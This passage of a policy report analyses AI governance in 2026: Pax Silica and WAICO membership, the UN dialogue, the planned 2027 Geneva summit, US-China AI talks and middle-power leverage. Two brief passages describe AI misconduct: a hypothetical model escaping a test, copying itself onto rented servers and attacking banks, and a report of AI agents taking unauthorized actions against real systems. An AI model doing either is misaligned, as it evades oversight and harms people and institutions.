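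The June summit also produced a joint statement on AI, signed by the United States and 34 other countries, which committed them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). Even if every country in Pax Silica signed it, at least eleven signatories were from outside the group. Those governments supported the American approach to regulation without joining the supply-chain arrangement.

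In New Delhi four months earlier, the American delegation had rejected global governance of AI. The June statement creates no regulator or legal duty, so it does not directly contradict that position. But it is an international text about how governments should regulate AI, and Washington had recruited supporters for it. The administration evidently accepts common positions on AI when it has drafted them and they favour fewer rules.

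Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who leads the initiative, called it "a two-way street" between the United States and its members. In IANS's *AI security* (2026) he listed $50 million in assistance for Panama, a school of advanced manufacturing planned with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The Panama project is a pilot for a digital system that would check the credentials and origin of shipments, so that chips, AI equipment and critical minerals could pass through ports faster. It would connect to the systems that customs officers, port operators and shippers already use. If it works, the State Department plans to extend it to other members.

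These projects are more concrete than most of WAICO's promises, but they too tie members to a larger partner. The Asia Society reports that Helberg, in an essay, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and recommended strong partnerships with the United States instead. In New Delhi, by contrast, Michael Kratsios had promised buyers of American technology "real AI sovereignty". Helberg's position will appeal less to India or Canada, which want to build some AI capability of their own. The restrictions on Anthropic's models had just shown all of these countries what dependence on the United States could mean.

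### Which middle powers joined

The table shows where the nine main middle powers in AI governance stood in early December 2026, along with four others whose choices are revealing.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, December 2025 | No |
| Japan | Yes, December 2025 | No |
| South Korea | Yes, December 2025 | No |
| Singapore | Yes, December 2025 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No |
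| India | Yes, February 2026 | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, June 2026 | Yes, July 2026 |
| Brazil | Not a known signatory | Yes, July 2026 |
| Indonesia | Not a known signatory | Yes, July 2026 |
| Malaysia | Not a known signatory | Yes, July 2026 |
| South Africa | Not a known signatory | Yes, July 2026 |
| Canada | Guest at the launch; not a known signatory | No |
| Switzerland | Not a known signatory | No |

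The WAICO column follows SESEC's list of 37 members. EconoTimes counted one more in November. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, is the source for the Emirates entry and also records Canada's guest status.

Six of the nine main middle powers are in Pax Silica and one, Brazil, is in WAICO. None is known to belong to both. All nine endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February alongside both superpowers, but each of these groups includes only one superpower.

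Southeast Asia is also divided. Seven members of ASEAN, the regional association, have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore, which chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, is in Pax Silica. The working group may now be one of the few places where WAICO and Pax Silica members meet regularly to discuss AI rules.

### What the telling cases gained

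Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June and the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. Between the two signings, it was listed among the countries represented on the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed body of heads of state and company executives. Kazakhstan exports minerals and borders both Russia and China, so it has obvious reasons to seek American investment and to avoid offending Beijing. The two groups also offer it different things, since Pax Silica is about supply chains and WAICO is mainly about training and technology. Washington does not seem to have made it choose between them. ITIF's count of Pax Silica signatories rose between June and August.

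India joined only the American group. It wants chips and investment, and in 2026 it also signed a Pax Silica declaration on critical technologies and semiconductor cooperation, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). India has not explained its absence from WAICO in detail, but rivalry is a likely reason. India presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and joining a Shanghai-based organisation with the same ambition would weaken that claim. India's absence also hurts WAICO. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, but they do not include the most populous country.

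Brazil made the opposite choice and became a founding member of WAICO. It had helped found BRICS with China and had also supported several AI summit texts. As a founding member, it can help shape the rules from the start, whereas at Évian it was a guest. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists joint research and narrower gaps in access to AI among the organisation's aims, both of which would appeal to a large country with few frontier developers.

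Indonesia had endorsed texts at both Bletchley and Seoul, so it was not shut out of the earlier summits. Joining WAICO gives it an additional source of training and technology. There is a stronger case that Malaysia and South Africa were excluded. Neither endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and France chose Kenya and Egypt as its African partners at Évian, although South Africa belongs to the G20. WAICO has hardly begun work, so it is unsurprising that none of the four has yet reported a large benefit from membership.

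### Hedging, or a cheap signature

*Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) calls Brazil's membership a hedge between the United States and China. That is plausible, but Brazil joined only one of the two groups, so the hedge must be that WAICO membership balances its reliance on American companies and its ties with the G7. India also hedges, but it joined the other group, Pax Silica. It did so the same week it hosted a Chinese delegation in New Delhi, and it remains a member of BRICS.

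Kazakhstan looks like the clearest case of hedging because it joined both groups, but it is hard to see how either signature would protect it if one of its partners turned against it. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. The WAICO agreement will bind its members once it is in force, but in early November only China had ratified it. So far Kazakhstan has gained two sets of meetings and given up very little. It is more accurate to call joining both groups easy than strategic, although membership could become useful later.

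WAICO membership could also become riskier. Saudi Arabia's hesitation over BRICS shows that governments sometimes fear how the United States will react if they join a group that includes China. If Washington made WAICO membership a reason to deny a country "trusted partner" access to American models, members would have to decide whether belonging was worth losing that access. Ratification will be an early test of their commitment, because it usually requires a government to defend the agreement at home and accept its obligations. A country that ratifies despite American pressure will have shown much stronger commitment than one that sent an ambassador to sign in July.

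Open models may offer better protection than joining either group. At Bletchley, Yi Zeng's roundtable warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous. The same fact is reassuring to a government that has watched Washington restrict Anthropic's models, because a foreign supplier cannot take away a model that already runs on the country's own computers. Blablová thinks China may now look like a more stable and predictable partner than the United States. But a government that relies on open Chinese models still needs newer versions and chips to run them, and both depend on decisions made abroad.

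A country in both groups could also act more easily as an intermediary, since it would hear both sides' positions early. Kazakhstan is in that position, but it currently has little to mediate. Pax Silica deals with supply chains and light regulation, and WAICO deals with training and technology. Neither group is negotiating limits on the most dangerous models, and the United States and China have not asked a country in both groups to help them start such talks.

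## Geneva as neutral ground: the UN dialogue of 2026 and the summit planned for 2027

Switzerland has joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. The United Nations held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and in June 2027 the Swiss government will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Every UN member state had a seat at the dialogue, but Switzerland decides whom to invite to the summit.

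While Switzerland was preparing the 2027 summit, the United States and China began bilateral talks on AI, and their presidents discussed it in Shenzhen in November 2026. A host that wants to bring the two together therefore has to offer something they cannot get by talking directly.

### From two resolutions to one dialogue

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. In 2024 it adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China. The American resolution, adopted in March, encouraged governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and to use it for development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that fits China's complaints about American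 export controls. The United States still co-sponsored it.

The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and neither is binding. The United States and China could support each other's texts because doing so committed them to almost nothing, much as in New Delhi two years later. Still, no government had to persuade a host to let China in, or worry about how China's presence would look at home.

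In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a regular dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The United Nations (2026) describes the dialogue as a platform where all governments and other interested groups discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its first co-chairs were two UN ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. López called it a universal forum that would connect existing initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

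This arrangement removes most of the decisions that a summit host makes about China. Nobody draws up a guest list, and each government chooses the rank of its own delegate. The co-chairs write a summary, so there is no declaration for a government to refuse. The disadvantage is that the summary does not bind even the governments that agree with it.

### A panel that Washington voted against

The Assembly appoints the scientific panel's 40 members for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. The same limit applies to the United States and China, despite their lead in AI. Like the International AI Safety Report that Britain started, the panel reviews existing research and does not tell governments what to do.

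The United States led the first UN resolution on AI in 2024, but in February 2026 it voted against the panel's membership, arguing that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel went ahead after a vote of 117 to 2, with China in favour and only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition.

The vote shows that a superpower cannot stop the UN's work by staying away, as it might at a summit whose host badly wants it to come. But the panel depends on people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for American companies. It can use what those companies publish regardless of Washington's view of the UN, though unpublished test results would be harder to get without American help.

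The panel's 40 experts finished their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). This was very little time for such a large subject, and the panel called the report preliminary. The report gave governments without their own testing institutes an account of the risks that was not written by either superpower.

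### The dialogue of July 2026

The dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July at Palexpo, a convention centre in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more countries attended than have endorsed any AI summit's declaration. Some 20 or 30 UN members did not come, and well over half of the delegations must have come without a minister.

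According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the organisers divided the discussions into four themes, which included AI's social, economic and cultural effects, its safety, and the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it. CADE reports that the discussions kept returning to bridging that gap, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation.

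Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, so these priorities are unsurprising. They are also very different from the concern with catastrophic misuse at Bletchley. A forum where every state has an equal say will spend much of its time on what most states need. That is fair to them, but it makes the dialogue a poor place to work out how the United States and China should handle their most dangerous models.

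The prominence of human rights is more surprising because the New Delhi Declaration, which both superpowers endorsed, did not mention them. But co-chairs can report a theme that many delegations raised without asking the other delegations to endorse it.

The setting suited China. Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, asked governments to uphold the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance. He said digital sovereignty meant that countries could choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Washington had gathered 34 other countries behind its own statement on AI less than two weeks earlier, so the remark was fairly clearly aimed at the United States. Jia also invited delegates to China's AI conference in Shanghai, where China could recruit for WAICO a week after defending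 the UN's central role in AI governance.

In New Delhi, the United States had already criticised the dialogue. UN secretary-general António Guterres took the opposite position at the opening in Geneva and called for a global governance mechanism. He said any future agreement had to be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially for children.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit.

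### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

Geneva officially became the host of the 2027 summit in February 2026, during the week of the New Delhi summit. On 12 August the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, settled the main plans. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One priority is using AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and the other is the conditions for developing and using it responsibly.

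The government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit. It also plans to accept sponsorship, but says sponsors must have no influence on the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. This rule is sensible after New Delhi, where policymakers compared the event to a trade fair. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the rule works, because a sponsor can affect the atmosphere of a summit without changing its agenda.

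Physicist Fabiola Gianotti is the government's delegate in overall charge of the preparations. From 2016 to 2025 she directed CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which many governments fund jointly. During that time, CERN's member states ended its cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, so she has seen politics limit a scientific partnership. Her tasks include attracting senior figures from Switzerland and abroad and supporting any projects that emerge from the summit. The ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications has the lead, and the foreign ministry assists it.

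That ministry's head, Albert Rösti, told a business forum in Bern in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers "the best basis" for investing in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that he linked "innovation" mainly to Swiss companies and researchers and "trust" to governments. He added that many questions about regulating AI were too large for one country to answer.

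Rösti was speaking to Swiss business, so he had reason to put investment first. At the UN dialogue in July, he had asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that puts people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). France and India also used their summits to attract investors. This need not harm a host's diplomacy, but it takes up the time of the few ministers who also handle that diplomacy. The largest AI investors are American, so a host courting them may hesitate to propose anything the US government dislikes.

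Switzerland is working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the summit in 2028. Planning together could keep work from lapsing when the host changes, which has been a problem for the series. The work on risk thresholds that ministers began in Seoul, for example, lapsed when France took over as host. The two hosts could give a working group two years to finish a difficult task. The Emirates also belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica, so they regularly meet Chinese and American officials in settings where Switzerland is absent.

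Guy Parmelin, Switzerland's president for 2026, has called on smaller states to organise themselves. An organiser of small states presses their demands on the large ones, while a neutral host tries to make none of its own. Switzerland could do both if the small states made modest requests, such as access to test results or warnings about accidents, but it would struggle if they wanted limits that one superpower opposed. The Swiss presidency changes hands every January, so Parmelin will not be president when the summit opens.

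### Whom Switzerland invites, and when

The August plans list the guests as representatives of governments, international organisations, science, business and civil society. ICTjournal's account of the plans does not name any countries or specify the guests' rank. Every earlier host invited both superpowers in some form, which sets a strong precedent for inviting them again. A neutral country would make a much bigger statement by leaving either out than by inviting it.

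Switzerland's neutrality also makes inviting China easier to defend at home than it was for Britain, an American ally. If Switzerland held a closed session on how models fail safety tests, it would still face the same problem of deciding which governments could hear the details.

The host has less control over the rank of the delegates. China has sent two vice-ministers and a vice-premier to these summits, and the United States has sent two vice-presidents and a science adviser. Neither Xi nor Trump has attended one in person. The two presidents now meet often, which might make them more likely to attend the Geneva summit, but also gives them less reason to travel there to see each other.

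The summit's dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, suit Switzerland because they are well away from the holidays that clashed with the New Delhi summit, and governments knew them many months ahead. But the New Delhi text was almost finished before delegations arrived, so if Switzerland wants Chinese and American officials to shape the Geneva text, it needs them in drafting meetings by early 2027. Inviting the two presidents in May would be too late for that.

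### Washington and Beijing open their own channel

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

On 25 and 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced that their dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The US said the next exchange would be "by November 2026" and China said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also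 agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice on evaluating advanced models before their release. This is remarkable because China had stayed out of the texts on testing at Bletchley and Seoul, and the American government was now proposing to discuss the subject with China directly.

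Public statements still do not say who will staff the alert channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps would matter if, for example, an American company discovered that one of its models had escaped from a test, copied itself onto rented servers in Singapore and begun attacking Chinese banks. The company would tell the US government, and officials there would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Someone in Washington would then contact someone in Beijing, who would have to decide whether to believe the warning and what to do about it.

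The September announcements establish that the call can be made, but they don't specify which incidents require one, how quickly it must be made, or whether the Chinese official may ask for technical details. The channel does not include Singapore, which has the servers and could switch them off.

### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC leaders' meeting, which China hosted. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, and they expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

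According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should co-ordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC News afterwards that both leaders thought some limits on AI were positive, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Trump*, 2026).

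Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If both governments mean it, this commitment is broader than anything they had agreed before. Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment also resembles the principle of human responsibility in the REAIM text that both countries had declined to endorse in A Coruña nine months earlier. But the evidence is one American official's description in a television interview. The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but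 no military commitment. Bessent also used two versions, "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second would allow software to choose a single target without a person if the strike was not considered major.

Later that day Vladimir Putin joined them for the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Even the point on nuclear war, which promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, does not mention human control over nuclear decisions. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, judged that the three governments' accounts of the meeting reflected more symbolism than substance.

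The declaration could still affect AI because the three presidents committed to reforming the UN to conform to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security", without saying how. Washington already thinks the UN has gone beyond its mandate on AI, so it may see the dialogue and the panel as work that a reformed UN should drop. China presumably disagrees, since it calls the UN the main channel.

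Rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent remotely in foreign data centres. Trump also told the APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). The day before, Xi had urged Asia-Pacific economies to co-ordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Trump's two statements are consistent if he accepts limits that he negotiates with Xi but rejects limits that a larger group sets for him.

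### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November, ten days before Shenzhen, six countries, among them France and Canada, tried to go ahead without either superpower. They signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

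Six countries is fewer than the ten, including the United States, that joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. The companies' signatures partly make up for this, because OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models in the world and their promises apply to those models whatever the US government thinks of the Call. No Chinese company is known to have signed, so Chinese models are not known to be covered in this way. Wording such as "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when outside testing applies to it.

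On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Both the New York dialogue and the Geneva summit fall within that year, but neither is set up to negotiate such a framework, since the dialogue ends in a summary and the summits have ended in voluntary declarations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

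### Less to do, or something to build on?

Direct talks between Washington and Beijing remove one role that summit hosts used to play. At Bletchley, Britain could fairly say that it had brought American and Chinese officials onto the same stage to discuss AI safety. By late November 2026, the two presidents had already met three times that year, and their officials had a separate dialogue. A Swiss offer to carry messages between them would add little. Cooper and Mo warned in 2013 that middle powers lose room to act when Washington and Beijing settle matters themselves, and their warning applies here with some force.

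The same talks also make it easier for hosts to invite China. They have had to worry that contact with China would look disloyal to the United States, but Washington can hardly object to a Chinese delegation in Geneva when Trump has travelled to Shenzhen and asked for more cooperation on AI. This matters a good deal to a country like Switzerland, which wants American investment.

The two governments have also left much unsettled, and some of it affects other countries. The alert channel and the Paris Call both provide for warnings about serious incidents, but they cover different groups of countries, and most of the world belongs to neither. Governments could use a summit in Geneva to agree on what counts as a serious incident and whom to tell when one affects a third country. This is dull, technical work that suits a neutral host. It would not require either superpower to slow its AI development,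 and it could start from a principle that both have already accepted.

Switzerland would find it harder to lead on testing methods because it is not a member of the international network of testing institutes. Singapore or Britain, which are members, could lead that work more convincingly, perhaps with a wider group of governments adopting the result in Geneva.

Trump's attitude to larger groups is the main obstacle. He may regard even a shared definition of an incident as the kind of "globalist" rule he promised to oppose. But in Gyeongju and New Delhi, his government accepted voluntary texts that created no new body. A Swiss proposal would have to take the same form, and would probably be just as shallow.

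Relations between the United States and China could also change before June. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, their dispute over chips is getting worse, and much seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the bilateral dialogue stalled, officials already preparing for Geneva together could keep talking without either side having to ask for it. Switzerland therefore has a good reason to bring the people who run that dialogue into its drafting meetings early, while both governments are still willing to send them.

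## The 2026 dispute over how much leverage middle powers have

Switzerland can offer Washington and Beijing a place to meet and a text to discuss, but getting either government, or a company that builds frontier AI, to act against its own wishes takes leverage. A state has leverage when it can withhold something the other side needs and bear the consequences. Two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Vashistha wrote in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world had little say over AI. Other analysts argued throughout the year about whether this was inevitable.

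### The American cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to end all foreign access to two of the most capable AI models in the world: Mythos, the company's most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited version for the public. The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

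Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the order as an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, until the government lifted the controls.

The administration also restricted OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, and later relented. It is unclear whether it used a formal order or informal pressure. Winter-Levy and co-authors write in one place that officials "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI into limiting access, and in another that they barred it from releasing the model publicly. The difference matters to foreign governments because they can read a formal order and plan around it, which they can't do with informal pressure.

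The fifteen partner countries had made an arrangement with the supplier, as a prudent customer would, but it did not protect them from the supplier's own government. The restriction was short, but its end is little evidence of how much leverage foreign countries have, because American customers had also lost access to the models and had at least as much reason to complain.

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman called smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" and expected American and Chinese dominance of AI to make their problems worse. Brookings is more hopeful, but it describes a process that supports his view. As foreign AI moves from offices into factories and infrastructure, more data builds up inside the supplier's systems, and leaving becomes more expensive every year.

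Still, a dependent country can have leverage if its supplier also depends on it. South Korea, for example, needs American processors, but American AI companies need its memory chips. Rachman's conclusion is most convincing for countries that buy AI and sell nothing AI companies need.

### Gaining influence from uncertainty

Tran is the most optimistic about what middle powers can do, and starts from the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their answers. The largest models are so complex that even full access to one may not reveal why it gave a particular answer, and different methods of explaining the same answer can contradict each other. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures. Drug regulators can similarly approve a medicine based on trial results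 without fully understanding how it works.

In Tran's account, this gives authority to whoever runs procedures that others trust. The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A technically competent third state could certify systems for both, or translate one country's rules into terms the other can use. Such a state also benefits from staying ambiguous about which side it will finally choose. Nobody knows whose technology or rules will prevail, so waiting keeps its options open and gives both powers a reason to court it.

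Tran finds a different version of this in each of three countries:

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while it relies on the United States for security. When Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- Singapore aligns selectively, working with each power on particular subjects. It offers testing tools and governance frameworks that companies from any country can use, and much of the region's data passes through its cables and data centres.
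- India tries to change what the negotiation is about. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

Tran combines case studies with process tracing, which follows a sequence of events to see how one step led to the next. Tran uses terms from network theory but does not measure any network or claim that a more central state always has more leverage. All three countries are plausible brokers, and the paper does not compare them with an ambiguous state that gained nothing. It can therefore show how ambiguity might produce influence, but not how often it does.

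South Korea's waivers are evidence of leverage, since Washington made an exception it did not have to make. But they protected Korean factories and had nothing to do with how either superpower governs AI. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers, and Tran accepts that they depended on American discretion.

Tran gives no example of the United States or China accepting a Singaporean certificate in place of its own checks. India has done better since Tran wrote, because both superpowers endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, but it was mostly about development and required almost nothing of them. All three countries now belong to Pax Silica, so they are also less ambiguous than the theory requires.

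### Building enough capacity to keep a choice

A September 2026 Brookings paper recommends that middle powers rely less on diplomacy and more on assets they own. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China in every part of AI, and proposes "modular sovereignty", in which governments keep control of a few important layers and depend on others for the rest. Middle powers would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country controlled its own applications.

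According to the paper, the best opening is in AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less entrenched. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, so competing on price would fail. Brookings recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a government may care more about who controls a system than about what it costs.

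Public purchasing would pay for much of this. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 1% of that to systems from the coalition would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer in the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres. Firm orders would also let companies borrow before they had built anything, as early airline orders did for Airbus.

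Brookings acknowledges that the whole effort might cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public sources could provide tens of billions. It suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, backed by 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so a coalition seeking independence would still need American chips for its first project.

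Washington might object as well. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the American statement on AI in June. The draft said that signing up to Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The obvious target was WAICO, but the draft did not name China. Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies.

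Others doubt that a coalition would form at all. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions the assumption in Mark Carney's Davos speech that middle powers are a group. IP Quarterly, a foreign-policy magazine, compares today's proposals with the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of developing countries that tried to stay out of the Cold War. Today's middle powers have far more money, better universities and stronger armed forces than that movement had, but the magazine still rates their chances of aligning as poor. Japan and South Korea, for example, have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer.

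The coalition's advocates can answer that it does not need every middle power to join. Brookings proposes starting with one funded project and a few governments and companies, and admitting others later. That would avoid repeating what happened with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Starting small would also leave out most middle powers at first, including several that have hosted or will host AI summits.

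### What summits are for if AI's makers won't listen

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment raises a more basic objection in *What AI Summits Are For*. He writes that the United States and China now regard AI as a matter of national importance and will fight off attempts by others to dictate its pace or shape. A gathering of countries without frontier developers therefore cannot produce the binding treaties and global safety standards that some hoped for at Bletchley. AI has also grown too large for a single forum, because it now affects defence, trade and domestic politics.

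Leicht still wants summits, because people who understand the technology can use them to tell governments what is coming, and governments can say what they need and strike narrow deals. He would judge a summit by the trade agreements, industrial policies and AI adoption plans that follow it. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers could even lead in adapting frontier AI to government and the economy.

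He also replies directly to the Brookings plan, arguing that middle powers are preparing for a world with many centres of power while frontier AI is concentrating in one or two countries. A government that builds its own system and turns away from both superpowers could lose access to both if the world turns out to have only two centres.

Leicht still thinks middle powers have some leverage. He has argued since January 2025 that they should find a bottleneck between progress in AI and its effects in the real world and build their foreign policy around it (Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*). He disagrees that regulation or summit diplomacy can substitute for such a bottleneck.

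According to Winter-Levy and co-authors, how much concentration matters depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between those models and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, losing access is a disaster and Washington has more reason to restrict it. If the gap is small, a country that loses access can switch to an open model and lose little. Tran cites a 2024 estimate that open models were five to twelve months behind the best closed ones. A hospital could tolerate that delay much more easily than a cyber-defence agency could.

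Narrow deals also have weaknesses. Washington can easily override them, as the June cut-off showed, and governments that bargain one at a time are easy to play off against each other.

Leicht's distinction between sharing information and governing AI is also hard to maintain. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. Publishing these findings shares information, but it also gives other governments grounds to demand better safeguards.

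### The laws of twenty jurisdictions

Leicht's case against regulation is that middle powers cannot control how companies build frontier models and would do better to govern how people use them. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues tested part of this by reading what these countries have enacted. They covered twenty jurisdictions, including all nine of the main middle powers in AI governance, the European Union, France, Germany and Taiwan. None hosted a developer that had trained a model above a set computing threshold. The researchers also chose jurisdictions to cover a range of regions and because they could read the languages, so the sample is not statistically representative.

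They searched laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026, and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or society
- testing models or checking claims about them
- banning particular uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They also recorded when a full search found nothing, so they could distinguish a country without a rule from one they had not checked. Experts then reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. A language model helped extract much of the material, and a researcher checked every record.

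The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own. Testing is the clearest example. Only six of the 136 provisions on testing were binding, and most allowed organisations to assess themselves. Bans mostly covered uses of AI rather than its abilities, so governments usually have to wait for misuse before they can act.

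South Korea is the exception outside the EU. Its AI Framework Act and implementing decree require developers of powerful models to manage risks. Schwab and colleagues say in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to test their models, but in their detailed findings they count an article of the Korean act as such a requirement.

Even South Korea and the EU do not regulate the same models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts only models that are also among the most advanced and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules but not South Korea's.

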